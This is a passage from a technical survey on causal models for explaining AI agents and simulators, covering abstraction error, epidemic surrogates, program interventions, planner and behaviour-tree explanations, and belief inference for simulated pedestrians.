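This program is an SCM. Its variables are the share of people infected at the start, the three rates at each step and the state of the whole grid at each step. The background factors include a random number for each person at each step, which determines whether that person's state changes. A lockdown is do(α = 0) for a few steps, during which nobody infects a neighbour but infected people still recover.

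The summary records only the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people at each step. Comparing it with the grid requires two translations. The first, τ, turns a detailed state into a summary state, here by counting the people in each group. The second, ω, turns each intervention on the simulator into an intervention on the summary. For example, a lockdown on the grid from step 7 becomes a transmission rate of zero in the summary from step 7.

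The two models agree exactly if, for every intervention i in the set,

τ(simulator under i) = summary under ω(i)

The left side means intervening on the grid, running it and then counting people, while the right side means summarising first and intervening on the summary. Both models are random, so the equals sign means the two sides have the same probability distribution. The translation of interventions must also preserve their order, so if one intervention on the grid does everything another does and more, the same must be true of their translations.

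Counting people can discard information that the effect of an intervention depends on. If four infected people occupy a two-by-two block, eight susceptible people have one infected neighbour each. If the four are far apart, sixteen do. With α = 0.5, the expected number of new infections is 4 for the block and 8 for the scattered group. A summary that records only "four people are infected" must give the same prediction for both arrangements, so it can't be right about both. Total cholesterol has the same problem, because one change to the total can stand for several different changes to the parts.

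Dyer and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because their interventions set the share of people infected at the start and leave the arrangement to chance. But infections still cluster as the disease spreads. Dyer and colleagues consider an exact match between an agent-based model and a simple summary unrealistic, so they aim for a low abstraction error instead.

They measure disagreement between two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and infinite if the summary gives zero probability to something that happens in the simulator. By this measure the robot's equations would have an infinite error, because they rule out recharging at distance 2. An error figure therefore means little unless the explainer also reports the measure used.

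### Surrogates with and without lockdowns

A surrogate is a model that replaces a simulator and takes less compute to run. Dyer and colleagues built three kinds. The simplest uses the standard differential equations for an epidemic, which treat the population as well mixed. The second passes the output of those equations through a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next. The third is a recurrent network with no differential equations.

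The researchers fitted each kind of surrogate twice, using 1,000 simulator runs each time. One set varied the rates and the size of the initial outbreak but had no lockdowns. The other included lockdowns lasting five steps. The paper calls surrogates fitted to the first set "observationally trained", but acknowledges in a footnote that this is a misnomer, because the researchers set the rates in both cases. In the first set, however, no rate changed partway through a run.

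The researchers then tested every surrogate on new runs. The table gives the average squared error, and only the comparisons between figures matter.

| Surrogate | Fitted to runs with lockdowns? | Error on tests without lockdowns | Error on tests that include lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential equations | no | 4.36 | 22.39 |
| Differential equations | yes | 18.42 | 8.15 |
| Equations and network | no | 2.52 | 18.47 |
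| Equations and network | yes | 3.59 | 3.35 |
| Network only | no | 2.95 | 49.44 |
| Network only | yes | 4.13 | 3.48 |

In all three cases, the surrogates trained without lockdowns were more accurate on tests without lockdowns, so someone choosing a surrogate by its fit to ordinary runs would have picked them. On tests that included lockdowns, their errors were 2.7 to 14 times as large as those of the surrogates trained with lockdowns.

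The errors could also lead a government relying on the surrogate to conclude wrongly that lockdowns do not work. In one example, a lockdown at step 7 sharply reduced infections in the simulator, but the combined surrogate fitted without lockdowns predicted that infections would rise for a while and then return roughly to the path they would have taken without the lockdown.

Including lockdowns in the fitting made ordinary predictions less accurate. Dyer and colleagues describe the decline as minor, which is fair for the two surrogates with a network, but the error of the differential equations rose from 4.36 to 18.42. Those equations have no adjustable parts of their own, so the fitting could change only the translation of interventions, and one translation probably could not suit both kinds of run.

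These surrogates save computing time, but a person could not follow them as causal summaries on paper. Even the simplest one uses a neural network with 12,739 parameters to translate the three infection rates. A flexible translation also lets a modeller make a poor summary look consistent, much as deciding after each trial whether it counted as do(distance = 2) would. In the epidemic study the translation was fixed before the test runs, and an auditor should insist on the same.

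The paper also proves a bound on how many interventions can have a large disagreement. For example, if the average disagreement is 0.01, at most 2% of the interventions, by weight, can have a disagreement of 0.5 or more, because otherwise the average would be higher. The average is hard to compute for a complex simulator, so the theorem replaces it with a larger quantity, the cross-entropy, which researchers can estimate from runs. But the cross-entropy includes the simulator's own randomness, so for a noisy simulator it stays above zero even if the surrogate is perfect, and the bound may be too loose to be useful.

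### What agreement leaves open

Two models can agree on a set of interventions and still have different equations. Suppose a rival modeller writes energy needed := 11 × distance and has the robot recharge when its margin is below 10. With a battery of 50, the margins at distances 1 to 4 are 39, 28, 17 and 6, so the robot takes the same actions as under the original equations. But with the battery at 45 and the address at distance 3, the original margin is 15 and the robot recharges, while the rival margin is 12 and the robot delivers. An auditor should therefore vary the battery and the distance together, as well as one at a time.

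The exact condition compares distributions of outcomes under interventions, so it does not cover counterfactuals. Two models can match under every possible intervention and still give different answers about what would have happened on a past occasion. For example, the headwind and tailwind models of the robot's energy use have an abstraction error of zero relative to each other, but they differ on one particular trip.

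### Holding a value fixed while a program runs

The comparison also assumes that an intervention means the same thing in both models, which *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) shows may not be true. An intervention on an SCM replaces an equation, and the answer is the solution of the altered equations. An intervention on a program sets a value at the start and holds it for the whole run, so later instructions to change it have no effect.

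In their example, Alf has two neighbours, Bea and Cam. If Alf were in trouble, each neighbour would want to help, but not if the other was already helping. Each looks once to see whether the other is on the way. If not, each sets off and never looks again. As a program:

1. Bea checks whether Cam is going, and Cam checks whether Bea is going.
2. Bea goes if Cam was not going.
3. Cam goes if Bea was not going.

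When Alf is in trouble, both neighbours check, find nobody on the way, and go. If we hold "Bea is going" at true from the start, Cam checks, finds Bea on the way, and stays at home.

This could not happen in an SCM without loops. Suppose Bea and Cam both go under do(Alf is in trouble), and we then replace Bea's equation with the constant "goes". The old solution still satisfies every equation, because Bea's value was already "goes". Without loops there is only one solution, so Cam still goes. In general, if B and C would both be true under do(A), then C would also be true under do(A and B). Logicians call this rule cautious monotonicity.

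People rely on this rule whenever they hold a variable at its usual value and expect no change. Suppose the robot's software has a "delivering" flag that is off while the robot loads a parcel and switches on when it leaves. An engineer holds the flag on as a control, expecting no effect because the robot was going to deliver anyway. If the loading routine runs only while the flag is off, the robot leaves without the parcel.

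The natural reply is to treat the flag before loading and the flag after loading as two variables. With time stamps, "Bea is going at step 1" is false in the original run and "Bea is going at step 2" is true. Cam has already looked by step 2, so holding that value at true makes no difference to Cam. Holding the step 1 value at true does change what Cam does, but that value was false in the original run, so the rule doesn't apply.

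Ibeling and Icard accept that time stamps block the example, but they think requiring them is too strict. People often do not know a program's internal timing, especially if the program is a neural network. They point out that a request for a picture of a city might produce clouds and a blue sky, while a request for a city with a blue sky might produce no clouds.

*On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) makes the reply precise by proving that programs and equations are equivalent under three restrictions. The variables must have a time order in which only earlier ones influence later ones, the program may write each value only once, and holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway must change nothing. For every program that meets these restrictions, there is a set of equations that gives the same result under every computable intervention, and the reverse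 is also true.

Cautious monotonicity then holds for programs too. The requirement that harmless interventions stay harmless comes close to assuming this result, but the theorem is still useful for showing a modeller what to look for. The gridworld simulator is easy to put in this form because it has separate variables for the world, observation, memory and action at each step. A program that keeps overwriting one "margin" variable is not in this form until someone gives each new value its own name.

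Much the same holds when the simulator makes random choices. Ibeling (2018), in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models*, treats a random program as an ordinary program that reads from a list of coin flips. An intervention leaves the list unchanged, and the probability of a claim is the share of possible lists for which it is true. Keeping the list fixed corresponds to rerunning a simulator with the same seed, and it allows counterfactual claims as well as interventional ones.

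Without the restrictions, testing a program under some interventions shows very little about how it would behave under others. The 2018 proof by Ibeling and Icard uses programs that can detect an intervention. Such a program tries to flip a variable, checks whether its value changed, and flips it back. If the value did not change, an intervention is holding it fixed, and the program can switch to different behaviour. No inference rule that holds for all programs connects the result of one intervention with the result of another. A program could therefore match a causal summary on every intervention an auditor has tried and differ on the next one.

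Ordinary robot software is unlikely to behave this way. But an auditor who generalises from a few tested cases to many untested ones always assumes something about how the program works, and reading the code may be the only way to check that assumption.

### Systems that settle down

Time order is also easy to lose when an analyst measures a system only after it has settled. In the thesis *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, Dash (2003) objects to such reasoning because two operations on a model, intervening on a variable and letting the system reach equilibrium, may not commute, meaning that the result may depend on which is done first.

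Suppose a depot receives 6 new orders an hour, and its robots complete 2 orders an hour for each order in the queue. With 4 orders waiting, they complete 8 an hour and the queue shrinks. With 2 waiting, they complete 4 and the queue grows. The queue settles at 3, where the robots complete 6 an hour. An analyst who sees only settled data would find that completed orders always match new orders, and might write:

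- completed := new orders
- queue := completed ÷ 2

These equations correctly predict the effect of a change in new orders. If the rate rises to 8 an hour, the robots end up completing 8 an hour and the queue settles at 4. But under do(queue = 5), the equations predict that completed orders stay at 6 an hour, because they treat the queue as an effect. If a manager kept the queue at 5 by adding dummy orders, the robots would complete 10 an hour, because their policy is to work faster when the queue is longer. That policy could not be inferred from the settled data.

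Weinberger (2021), in *Intervening and Letting Go*, disputes the conclusion that equilibrium models are inadequate. Weinberger argues that some systems have two incompatible causal models, one that applies when someone fixes a certain variable and one that applies when the variable is free to change. The second model gives wrong predictions about interventions on that variable, but Weinberger sees no general reason to prefer the first.

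That seems right for forecasting how many orders the depot will complete. But an explanation of the robots' behaviour has to include how they respond to the queue, so the analyst needs data from before the queue settles, or an experiment that holds the queue fixed.

### Shortening the equations without losing interventions

A modeller can start from a large SCM and simplify it in ways that preserve the answers, instead of writing a small model and measuring its error. *Do Not Marginalize Mechanisms, Rather Consolidate!* (Willig, Zečević and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this. The user chooses which variables to keep and which interventions to allow. The method then merges the remaining equations, and the kept variables must have the same distribution as before under every allowed intervention. A correct consolidated SCM therefore has zero abstraction error relative to the large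 one under those interventions.

A row of dominoes shows how consolidating an SCM differs from deleting variables. In the full SCM, each domino falls if the one before it falls. Deleting the middle dominoes leaves "the last falls if the first falls", which can't be used to work out what happens if someone holds the third one upright. The consolidated equation says that the last domino falls if the first does, unless someone holds or pushes a domino in between, in which case that domino determines the result. This equation is as short as the one left by deletion and works for a row of any length.

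Another example is the sharpness of a milling tool, which falls by 15% each day under average use. A day-by-day model needs one equation per day, but the consolidated version is a single formula, 0.85ᵗ, where t is the number of days since the last sharpening. On day 14, it gives a sharpness of 0.10 if nobody has sharpened the tool, and 0.72 if someone sharpened it on day 12.

Willig and colleagues also apply the method to an agent in a simple platform game. The agent can collect a coin worth 3 points, pick up a power-up worth 1, defeat an enemy worth 9 and reach a flag worth 2. It needs the power-up to defeat the enemy. The full SCM mixes the rules of the game with the agent's decisions, and its graph has so many arrows that the policy is hard to see. The researchers keep only the distances to each object and the agent's planned sequence of targets, and allow interventions that forbid the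 agent to target the coin or the enemy.

The resulting policy was to collect the coin unless an intervention forbade it, then go to the flag. This follows from the full equations, in which the agent targets the power-up only if the cost of reaching it is less than its reward of 1. The cost is 1 + 0.5 × distance, which is never below 1, so the agent never goes for the power-up. It therefore can't defeat the enemy, although the power-up and the enemy are together worth 10 points.

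Repeating this calculation turns up a discrepancy. The equations printed in the paper's appendix send the agent to the flag only if the flag is worth more than every other target. The coin remains a target after the agent has collected it, and it is worth 3 while the flag is worth 2, so the agent seems to stop after the coin. The equations were probably meant to drop the coin from the comparison once the agent had collected it. The slip does not affect the finding about the power-up. One advantage of written equations is that a reader can find such mistakes without having the game.

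Willig and colleagues say that the simplified equation lets them reject the policy without running costly trials. This works because the agent's rules were already in the SCM. For an agent controlled by a neural network, someone would first have to write or learn the large SCM, and consolidation would preserve any mistakes in it. The result is also limited to the chosen interventions. For example, raising the power-up's reward to 2 would make the agent target it, since the cost in this game never exceeds 1.71, but a user would need the full equations to confirm this.

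### When causal structure improves prediction

Agreement with a simulator is useful to an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions before choosing one. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested whether a model predicts these consequences better if it has the form of an SCM. The experiments used seven artificial SCMs with 10 or 20 variables and known equations, so the true result of every action was available.

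The causal model had a small neural network for each variable and learned which variables depend on which others. An action replaced the equation of the variable it targeted, as the do-operator does. Madapathi compared the causal model with three unstructured models, each using a single neural network to predict the whole next state. All the models learned from 10,000 steps in which random interventions changed one variable at a time.

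A planner then used each model to choose among six actions. It simulated three steps ahead, discarded any action with an unsafe predicted result, and took no action if none remained. The score measures how often the planner's choices were unsafe. It is 0 for a planner that uses the true equations and 1 for one that assumes its actions change nothing.

| Model | 10 variables, one changed | 10 variables, two changed | 20 variables, one changed | 20 variables, two changed |
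|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best unstructured model | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal model with the true graph supplied | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Causal model with learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In the smaller systems with one variable changed, the causal model's advantage over the best unstructured model was within the noise. The advantage was clearer when an action changed two variables at once, which never happened in training. This is expected from modularity, because a model with separate equations can combine two changes it learned separately, while a single network may need examples of the combination.

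The figures for the best unstructured models include a correction to how they handle actions. Madapathi overwrote the variables each action targets with the right values and let the network predict what followed, which improved the safety scores of all three models. An unstructured model can therefore gain part of the benefit of a causal graph without having one, as long as someone knows which variables each action sets.

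The last row of the table shows a causal model that learned its own internal variables instead of using the observed ones. In the 10-variable systems, it predicted the next step about as well as the unstructured models but was the worst of all at choosing safe actions. It treated an action on the third observed variable as an intervention on the third internal variable, although nothing in the training made the two correspond. In the terms of the epidemic example, the model translated interventions incorrectly, and its good one-step predictions did not reveal the error.

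A correct graph was also not enough to match the planner with the true equations. In the 10-variable systems, the causal model found every arrow and no extra ones, but it still performed much worse than that planner. The version given the true graph from the start did too. The remaining errors came from fitting the equations to noisy data and from starting each prediction with a noisy measurement.

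The paper withdraws a much stronger claim from its first version, which reported that its model had 36 times fewer safety violations than a Transformer, a common type of neural network. The model had learned none of the 8 arrows in the true graph, but the first version counted this as an error of only 8 arrows and described the graph as precisely recovered. The safety test had also used action values outside the range used in training. When Madapathi moved them inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. An outsider could have spotted the empty graph by comparing two published numbers, but finding the problem with the test required rerunning the code.

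These experiments give the causal model an advantage, because the artificial systems had the same form as its equations and the planner could observe every variable. Madapathi also points out that if an agent sees the full state, and no hidden factor affects both its actions and their results, an unstructured model can learn the right predictions from enough data. Causal structure should matter most when data are scarce or an action is unlike those in training.

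### When to use the equations

An advantage of simulation is that the agent's own software makes the decision. But a single run of a detailed simulator can take a lot of computation, and answering many questions takes many runs. A causal summary with a known abstraction error can answer most of these questions with little computation, leaving the simulator for cases where the summary is unreliable or a mistake would be serious.

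Equations can also support claims that no number of simulator runs could establish. Anyone can prove from the robot's equations that it delivers exactly when its battery is at least 10 × distance + 20. The proof covers every battery level and distance, including those nobody has simulated. Ibeling and Icard prove that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish with a given result under an intervention. Equations without loops don't have this problem, because a person can always solve them in order.

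Readability often conflicts with accuracy. The engineer could repair the robot's summary by adding a variable for the slope of the street and setting energy use on the steep street to 25 units per unit of distance. The error over the four distances would fall to zero, and the summary would still be easy to follow. But a town with fifty unusual streets would need fifty exceptions. It may then be better to keep the simple equations and publish a list of the addresses where they fail.

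Sometimes no simulator is available, because the agent works in the real world or its owner will not share one. Equations fitted to logs may then be the only option, but their abstraction error is unknown because they can be checked only against real trials.

The simulator may also be wrong. If the street at distance 2 is actually flat and the simulator's map is mistaken, then the equations are right about that trip. The abstraction error would still be 0.25, because it measures only how often the equations and the simulator disagree. To find out which is right, someone has to send the real robot up the street with a power meter.

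## Causal models read off an agent's own program

In most cases so far, someone had to guess or estimate how the agent makes its decisions. But engineers wrote some agents' decision procedures in a form that people can read. An explainer can take the causal model's equations directly from such a program, and re-evaluating them repeats the calculation that produced the action. Researchers have done this for planners that solve an explicit model of their task and for robots that follow a behaviour tree.

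### A planner's calculation as an SCM

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard way to describe a task in which actions have uncertain results. It has four main parts:

- states, such as a robot's location and battery charge
- the actions the agent can take
- transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- rewards, R(s, a, s′), for making that transition

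A planning program uses these to compute the value V of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it always chooses well:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy is to take the action that gives the maximum.

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) write this calculation as an SCM in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*. They extend a method they introduced in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), and use two causal graphs. In one, the features of the current state cause the action. To answer a do-question, they change a feature, such as the battery charge, and look up what the existing policy does in the new state.

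In the other graph, the causes are the rewards, the transition probabilities and the values of later states. Answering a do-question about a reward or a probability means changing that number and solving the planning problem again, which may give a different policy. The discount factor is a background factor because the researchers don't expect anyone to want it named as a cause.

The value equation can contain loops. If a robot can move from A to B and back, the value of A depends on the value of B and vice versa. A task with a fixed number of steps has no such loops, because each value depends only on values with fewer steps remaining. For these tasks, Nashed and colleagues prove that their graph preserves the cause-effect relationships in the planner's calculation. For tasks without a time limit, they cut the graph off after a chosen number of steps, so the SCM only approximates the planner.

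### Why the robot went left

In the main example, a robot on a grid can reach four goals. At a junction, going left leads towards goal 2 with probability 0.6 and goal 1 with probability 0.4. Going right appears, from the published results, to lead towards goal 3 with probability 0.99 and goal 4 with probability 0.01.

Suppose goals 1 to 4 are worth 80, 80, 70 and 100. If we ignore discounting and the small penalty for each step, going left is worth 80 and going right is worth 0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × 100 = 70.3, so the robot goes left. The odds of reaching goal 1 or goal 2 don't matter, because both are worth 80. If going right reached goal 4 with probability p, it would be worth 70 + 30p, which is more than 80 when p is above 1/3. That probability is a cause of the choice, and about two-thirds of its possible values would have made the robot go right. Nashed and colleagues identify it as the only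 cause among the transition probabilities, with a responsibility score of 0.66.

In the next example, the goals have rewards of 80, −50, −40 and 100. Going left is worth about 2 and going right about −38.6, so the robot again goes left. Each reward can range from −100 to 100, and only one changes at a time.

| Goal | Reward | Chance of reaching it | Rewards that would reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
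| 1 | 80 | 0.4 after going left | below about −21 |
| 2 | −50 | 0.6 after going left | none |
| 3 | −40 | 0.99 after going right | above about 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.01 after going right | none |

The method also identifies the rewards of goals 1 and 3 as causes, with scores of 0.30 and 0.55. The rough calculation gives 0.39 and 0.49, and the omitted step costs and discounting may explain the difference. They are less likely to explain the mismatch in the score for the chance that going left leads to goal 2. The published score is 0.56, but with these rewards that chance would have to exceed about 0.91 to reverse the choice, which suggests a score near 0.09. Someone with the full model could recompute the score to find out whether the rough calculation or the published figure is wrong.

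The list of causes also depends on the permitted range of rewards. If rewards could go as low as −120, a low enough reward for goal 2 would reverse the choice, so goal 2's reward would count as a cause too.

Such an explanation can help a designer notice a badly designed reward. In one variant, the robot earns 2 points for each repair instead of losing 1. It still goes left at the junction, but the reward of goal 1 is no longer a cause, because the robot now plans to visit the repair station over and over and never reach goal 1. An observer who saw only the left turn could not detect this change.

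For explanations that cite future states, the researchers rank those states by how much each contributes to the expected value of the current one. They use this shortcut because forcing a state's value to a new number would contradict the rewards and probabilities that determine it, much as do(margin = 30) contradicted the delivery robot's definition of margin. In the second set of rewards, goal 1 contributes 0.4 × 80 = 32 and goal 2 contributes 0.6 × (−50) = −30, so the explanation cites goal 1 although the robot is more likely to reach goal 2. This ranking doesn't test what the robot would have done if the value of a future state had been different.

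### Scoring responsibility

Sometimes a variable affects the action only in combination with another. Suppose the delivery robot has a charge of 50, its battery holds at most 70, and the address is at distance 6. Even a full battery would leave a margin of only 10, so changing the charge alone does not lead to a delivery. But at distance 5, the robot would recharge if its charge were 50 and deliver if it were 70, so the charge affects the action once the distance also changes.

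Nashed and colleagues use a version of the Halpern-Pearl definition from before 2015, and it counts the battery as a cause here. If a variable matters only after k others have changed, its responsibility is 1/(1 + k). The battery has a responsibility of 1/2. The distance has a responsibility of 1, because changing it to 3 would be enough on its own for the robot to deliver.

Their algorithm, MeanRESP, refines this by counting how many alternative values of a variable change the action. It first changes only that variable. If no value changes the action, it also changes one other variable, then two, and so on, and divides the result by 1 + k, where k is the number of other variables changed. At each stage it averages over all the settings of the other variables.

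The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. A state in Lunar Lander, the moon-landing task, has eight features, and with 20 possible values for each, there are 20⁸, or about 26 billion, combinations. The researchers therefore also test random samples of the combinations. Sampling never mislabels a variable as a cause, because a variable gets a positive score only if a tested change alters the action. It can miss causes, but the chance of missing one with responsibility ρ after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. For 100 samples, this bound is 0.6% if ρ is 0.05 and 37% if ρ is 0.01. In their experiments, the scores changed little after about 2,000 samples.

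Even when the equations are faithful to the agent's program, the weight given to each cause can depend on the definition of causation. Nashed and colleagues compared responsibility scores under two versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition in four test environments. The average correlation was 0.80 in highway driving but only 0.39 in a taxi task. An auditor who recomputes a score therefore needs to know which definition and range of values were used.

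### What people thought of the planner's explanations

In the first of two user studies, 189 people watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway and ranked seven explanations of each. Four explanations came from the new method and cited state features, rewards, transition probabilities or future states. The other three came from older methods that pick features, rewards or probabilities by rules of thumb. All seven used the same sentence template.

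People preferred the new method's explanations to older ones that cited the same kind of information. But they ranked older explanations that cited state features above the new method's explanations that cited rewards or probabilities. The kind of information seems to have mattered at least as much as the method that selected it.

In one case, the older method explained that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The new method gave a clearly better explanation by adding that a collision in the left lane was an estimated two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. However, participants ranked the explanations by how well they felt each would help someone understand the car, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could predict the car's behaviour.

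In the second study, 199 people imagined being either passengers who could not intervene or drivers who could take control, and rated explanations for trust, understanding and necessity. The two groups differed significantly only in their ratings of explanations that cited future states (p = 0.005). The drivers also said whether they would take over after reading each explanation. They chose to take over least often after explanations based on state features, and seemed to do so most often after those based on rewards.

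### How a behaviour tree works

Engineers often program robots and video-game characters with behaviour trees. The leaves of the tree are conditions to check and actions to carry out, and the nodes above them determine the order. The program regularly sends a signal, called a tick, from the top of the tree. Each node that receives the tick runs and returns success, failure or "running". Two common types of node pass the tick on to their children:

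- A sequence runs its children from left to right and stops at the first one that does not succeed.
- A fallback runs its children from left to right and stops at the first one that does not fail.

The delivery robot's policy fits in a small tree:

- fallback
  - sequence
    - condition: is the margin at least 20?
    - action: deliver
  - action: recharge

With a margin of 10, the condition fails, so the sequence stops before the delivery and returns failure. The fallback then runs its next child, and the robot recharges.

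### From the tree to a causal model

Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, present a program that turns such a tree into an SCM. Each node gets one variable for whether it ran and another for what it returned. An action node also gets a variable for the action it chose, since one node may choose among several. The tree's structure supplies many of the equations. In the robot's tree, for example:

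- deliver runs := the condition succeeded
- recharge runs := the sequence failed

The structure does not show how the leaves interact with the world, so an engineer has to supply this. For each leaf, the engineer lists the variables it reads and those it can change. The engineer also provides a causal model of how the variables affect one another, such as how distance affects the energy needed.

However, the program can run a leaf's own code on different inputs to determine what the leaf would do, so nobody has to write an equation for the leaf's decision.

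If a leaf changes a variable that it or a later leaf reads, the program avoids a loop by giving the SCM two copies of the variable, one for before the change and one for after.

### Answering a "why" question

Love and colleagues answer questions of the form "why A and not B?", such as why the robot's condition failed instead of succeeding. The program restores the state recorded when the condition failed, finds every variable that could have influenced the result, and tries alternative values with the do-operator.

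The paper works through this question for a tree of the same shape, where the condition checks whether a variable X is true. There are four possible changes: the fallback does not run, the sequence does not run, the condition does not run, or X is true. In the first three cases, the condition returns no result, which doesn't count as success. Only do(X = true) makes it succeed, so the explanation is that the condition failed because X was false.

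If no single change is enough, the program tries pairs of changes, then larger combinations up to a set limit. It returns every explanation of the smallest size that works. If the robot did not deliver, the explanation could be that the condition failed, that the margin was 10 or that the distance was 4. All three are correct, but an ordinary user would learn very little from the first.

The SCM covers one tick, but a user can trace a cause further back by asking follow-up questions. The battery charge at the start of one tick is the charge at the end of the previous tick, so the user can ask why it was 50 and learn that the robot had just made another delivery. The program uses a log of past states and node results to answer questions about earlier ticks.

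### Recovering a planted cause

To test the method, the researchers ran a behaviour tree, changed one variable in the starting state and ran it again. If the robot behaved differently, they asked about the first difference and checked whether the explanations included the variable they had changed.

They did this 1,800 times with randomly generated trees of two to eight leaves. The behaviour changed in 687 cases, and in every one of these the explanations included the changed variable. No search took longer than 0.4 seconds.

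In a larger test, a simulated robot shows a person a sequence of symbols to repeat from memory, then decides whether to show the sequence again, move on or end the exercise. Its tree has 33 nodes, and the SCM has 177 variables. The researchers compared a typical simulated user with one who was frustrated or inattentive, reacted slowly or had a poor memory. The behaviour differed in 196 of 200 comparisons, and the method again found the changed variable every time. The searches took 0.5 seconds on average and at most 1.3 seconds.

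The perfect score is less impressive because the program should find the planted cause whenever the SCM matches the robot and its surroundings. Undoing the planted change takes a single intervention, and the program tries all single interventions on the possible causes. In the memory exercise, the researchers based the causal model of the user on the rules of their own simulation, so the test is a useful check that the software works but doesn't show how well the method performs when an engineer has misunderstood the user.

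The test also doesn't penalise long lists of explanations. In the memory exercise, the program gave 9.7 on average and as many as 37. Love and colleagues acknowledge that such lists need further filtering.

### Faithfulness by construction

An explanation of a decision is faithful if it correctly describes how the agent made that decision. For the StarCraft II graph, faithfulness was an open question, because two agents with different policies could get the same explanation. Explanations read off behaviour trees don't have this problem, because agents that follow different rules have different trees. Re-evaluating the equations reruns the agent's own decision rule, so there is no separate summary of the rule that could be wrong.

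This guarantee depends on copying the program correctly. Nashed and colleagues' printed equation for choosing an action compares only the values of the next states and leaves out the immediate reward. Suppose one action earns 10 points now and leads to a state worth 0, while another earns 0 now and leads to a state worth 5. The planner would take the first action, but the printed equation selects the second. This is probably a notation error, since the paper's causal graph includes immediate rewards. Running the original code, as the behaviour-tree method does for the leaves, avoids this kind of mistake.

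The program must also be deterministic, and the log must record every input it uses. Love and colleagues assume determinism and fix the random seed in their simulated exercise to satisfy this condition. An auditor who has the code and the log can check both conditions by rerunning past decisions and comparing the results with what the robot did. The auditor would also need evidence that the robot was running this version of the code at the time.

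The guarantee covers the decision rule but not the decision's effects in the world. Nashed and colleagues' robot goes left because, in its planner's model, going right has a low probability of leading to goal 4. Like the distance on the delivery robot's outdated map, that probability explains the choice even if it is wrong. Nashed and colleagues also point out that their method can't explain why an action with several possible outcomes had the outcome it did.

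For behaviour trees, the effects depend on the knowledge the engineer supplied. If the engineer forgets to list the battery among the variables that a delivery changes, the search will never identify an earlier delivery as the reason for a low charge. Love and colleagues discuss missing explanations of this kind, but gaps in the model can also produce false explanations. Suppose the robot drives fast if the distance is at least 5 and the margin is at least 30. With a battery of 70 and a distance of 4, its margin is 30 and it drives slowly. If the causal model has no arrow from distance to energy needed, the program will apply the speed rule correctly but with the margin still at 30, and its output will be that the robot would have driven fast at distance 5. In fact the margin would have fallen to 20, and the robot would still have driven slowly.

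### Search, readability and neural policies

The searches on behaviour trees were short because a single change could answer each question. The largest search tried 545 changes. If none had worked, the program would have had to try about 150,000 pairs, which would take around six minutes at the same speed. Larger combinations would take far longer.

The full SCM is also too large to read. The robot on the grid has 972 states and four actions, which gives about 3.8 million transition probabilities, nearly all zero. A person sees only the few variables the search selects. Those variables come from the program, so they may be node names or probabilities that mean little to a passenger. Translating them into familiar terms makes the explanation easier to follow, but the translation then has to be checked too.

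Many agents have no readable program of this kind, because their policy is a neural network. Nashed and colleagues also applied MeanRESP to neural policies for Lunar Lander and highway driving. The method can change a state feature, run the network and check whether the action changes, so this part of it still uses the agent's own computation. But the network contains no labelled rewards or transition probabilities to change. An analyst who explains the agent's actions by what it expects or wants has to infer those things from its behaviour.

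## Intervening on an agent's inferred beliefs and preferences

People often explain an action by what someone wants and believes. For example, a student walks to the canteen because she wants lunch and thinks the café is closed. An SCM can express this kind of explanation if some of its variables are mental states. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) designed such a model for simulated pedestrians and trained a neural network to infer the pedestrians' beliefs and preferences from their paths.

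### Three equations for a pedestrian

The simulated map has 24 places in six categories, such as food, study and exercise, with four places in each. Every pedestrian has fixed preferences among the places and believes each place to be either open or closed. In fact all the places are open, so the only possible mistake is to think that an open place is closed. The SCM has three equations:

- category := h₁(preferences, noise)
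- goal := h₂(category, beliefs, noise)
- path := h₃(goal, noise)

The first equation draws a category at random, weighted by the pedestrian's preferences. The second draws a place in that category, excluding any the pedestrian believes are closed. The third produces a path to the goal that is close to the shortest.

Suppose a pedestrian who wants food chooses the café 60% of the time, the canteen 30%, and two other places 5% each. Under do(believes the café is closed), the café's probability falls to zero and the others grow in proportion, so the canteen gets 75% and the other two get 12.5% each.

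### Inferring the hidden variables

Because an observer can see only a pedestrian's paths, the network takes as input ten earlier paths, five recent ones, and the current path so far. It estimates preferences from the earlier paths, and beliefs from the earlier and recent paths together. For example, if a pedestrian who often went to the café has stopped going, that is some evidence that they believe it is closed.

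The last part of the network, the goal head, predicts the destination from the estimated preferences, the estimated beliefs and a numerical summary of the current path. It uses the earlier paths only through those estimates. To answer a do(preference) or do(belief) query, a user overwrites the corresponding estimate and recomputes the prediction, without simulating the pedestrian again.

Doering and colleagues trained the network on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, using the true preferences, beliefs and goals from the simulator as labels. They then tested how often it picked the right destination on new walks by the same pedestrians.

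| Model | Half the path shown | Whole path shown |
|---|---|---|
| Network with editable beliefs and preferences | 36.3% | 55.6% |
| Same labels, but the goal head reads the raw data | 31.5% | 47.9% |
| Same paths, no labels for mental states | 31.5% | 45.8% |
| Current path only | 28.0% | 44.4% |
| Pedestrian's most visited place | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| Bayesian calculation that assumes near-shortest paths | 34.8% | 93.1% |

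The editable network initially outperformed the second model, but when the researchers repeated the comparison with five training runs per model, the second model did better, with 25.3% against 19.6%. They conclude that the main advantage of their design is that people can edit it, not that it predicts better.

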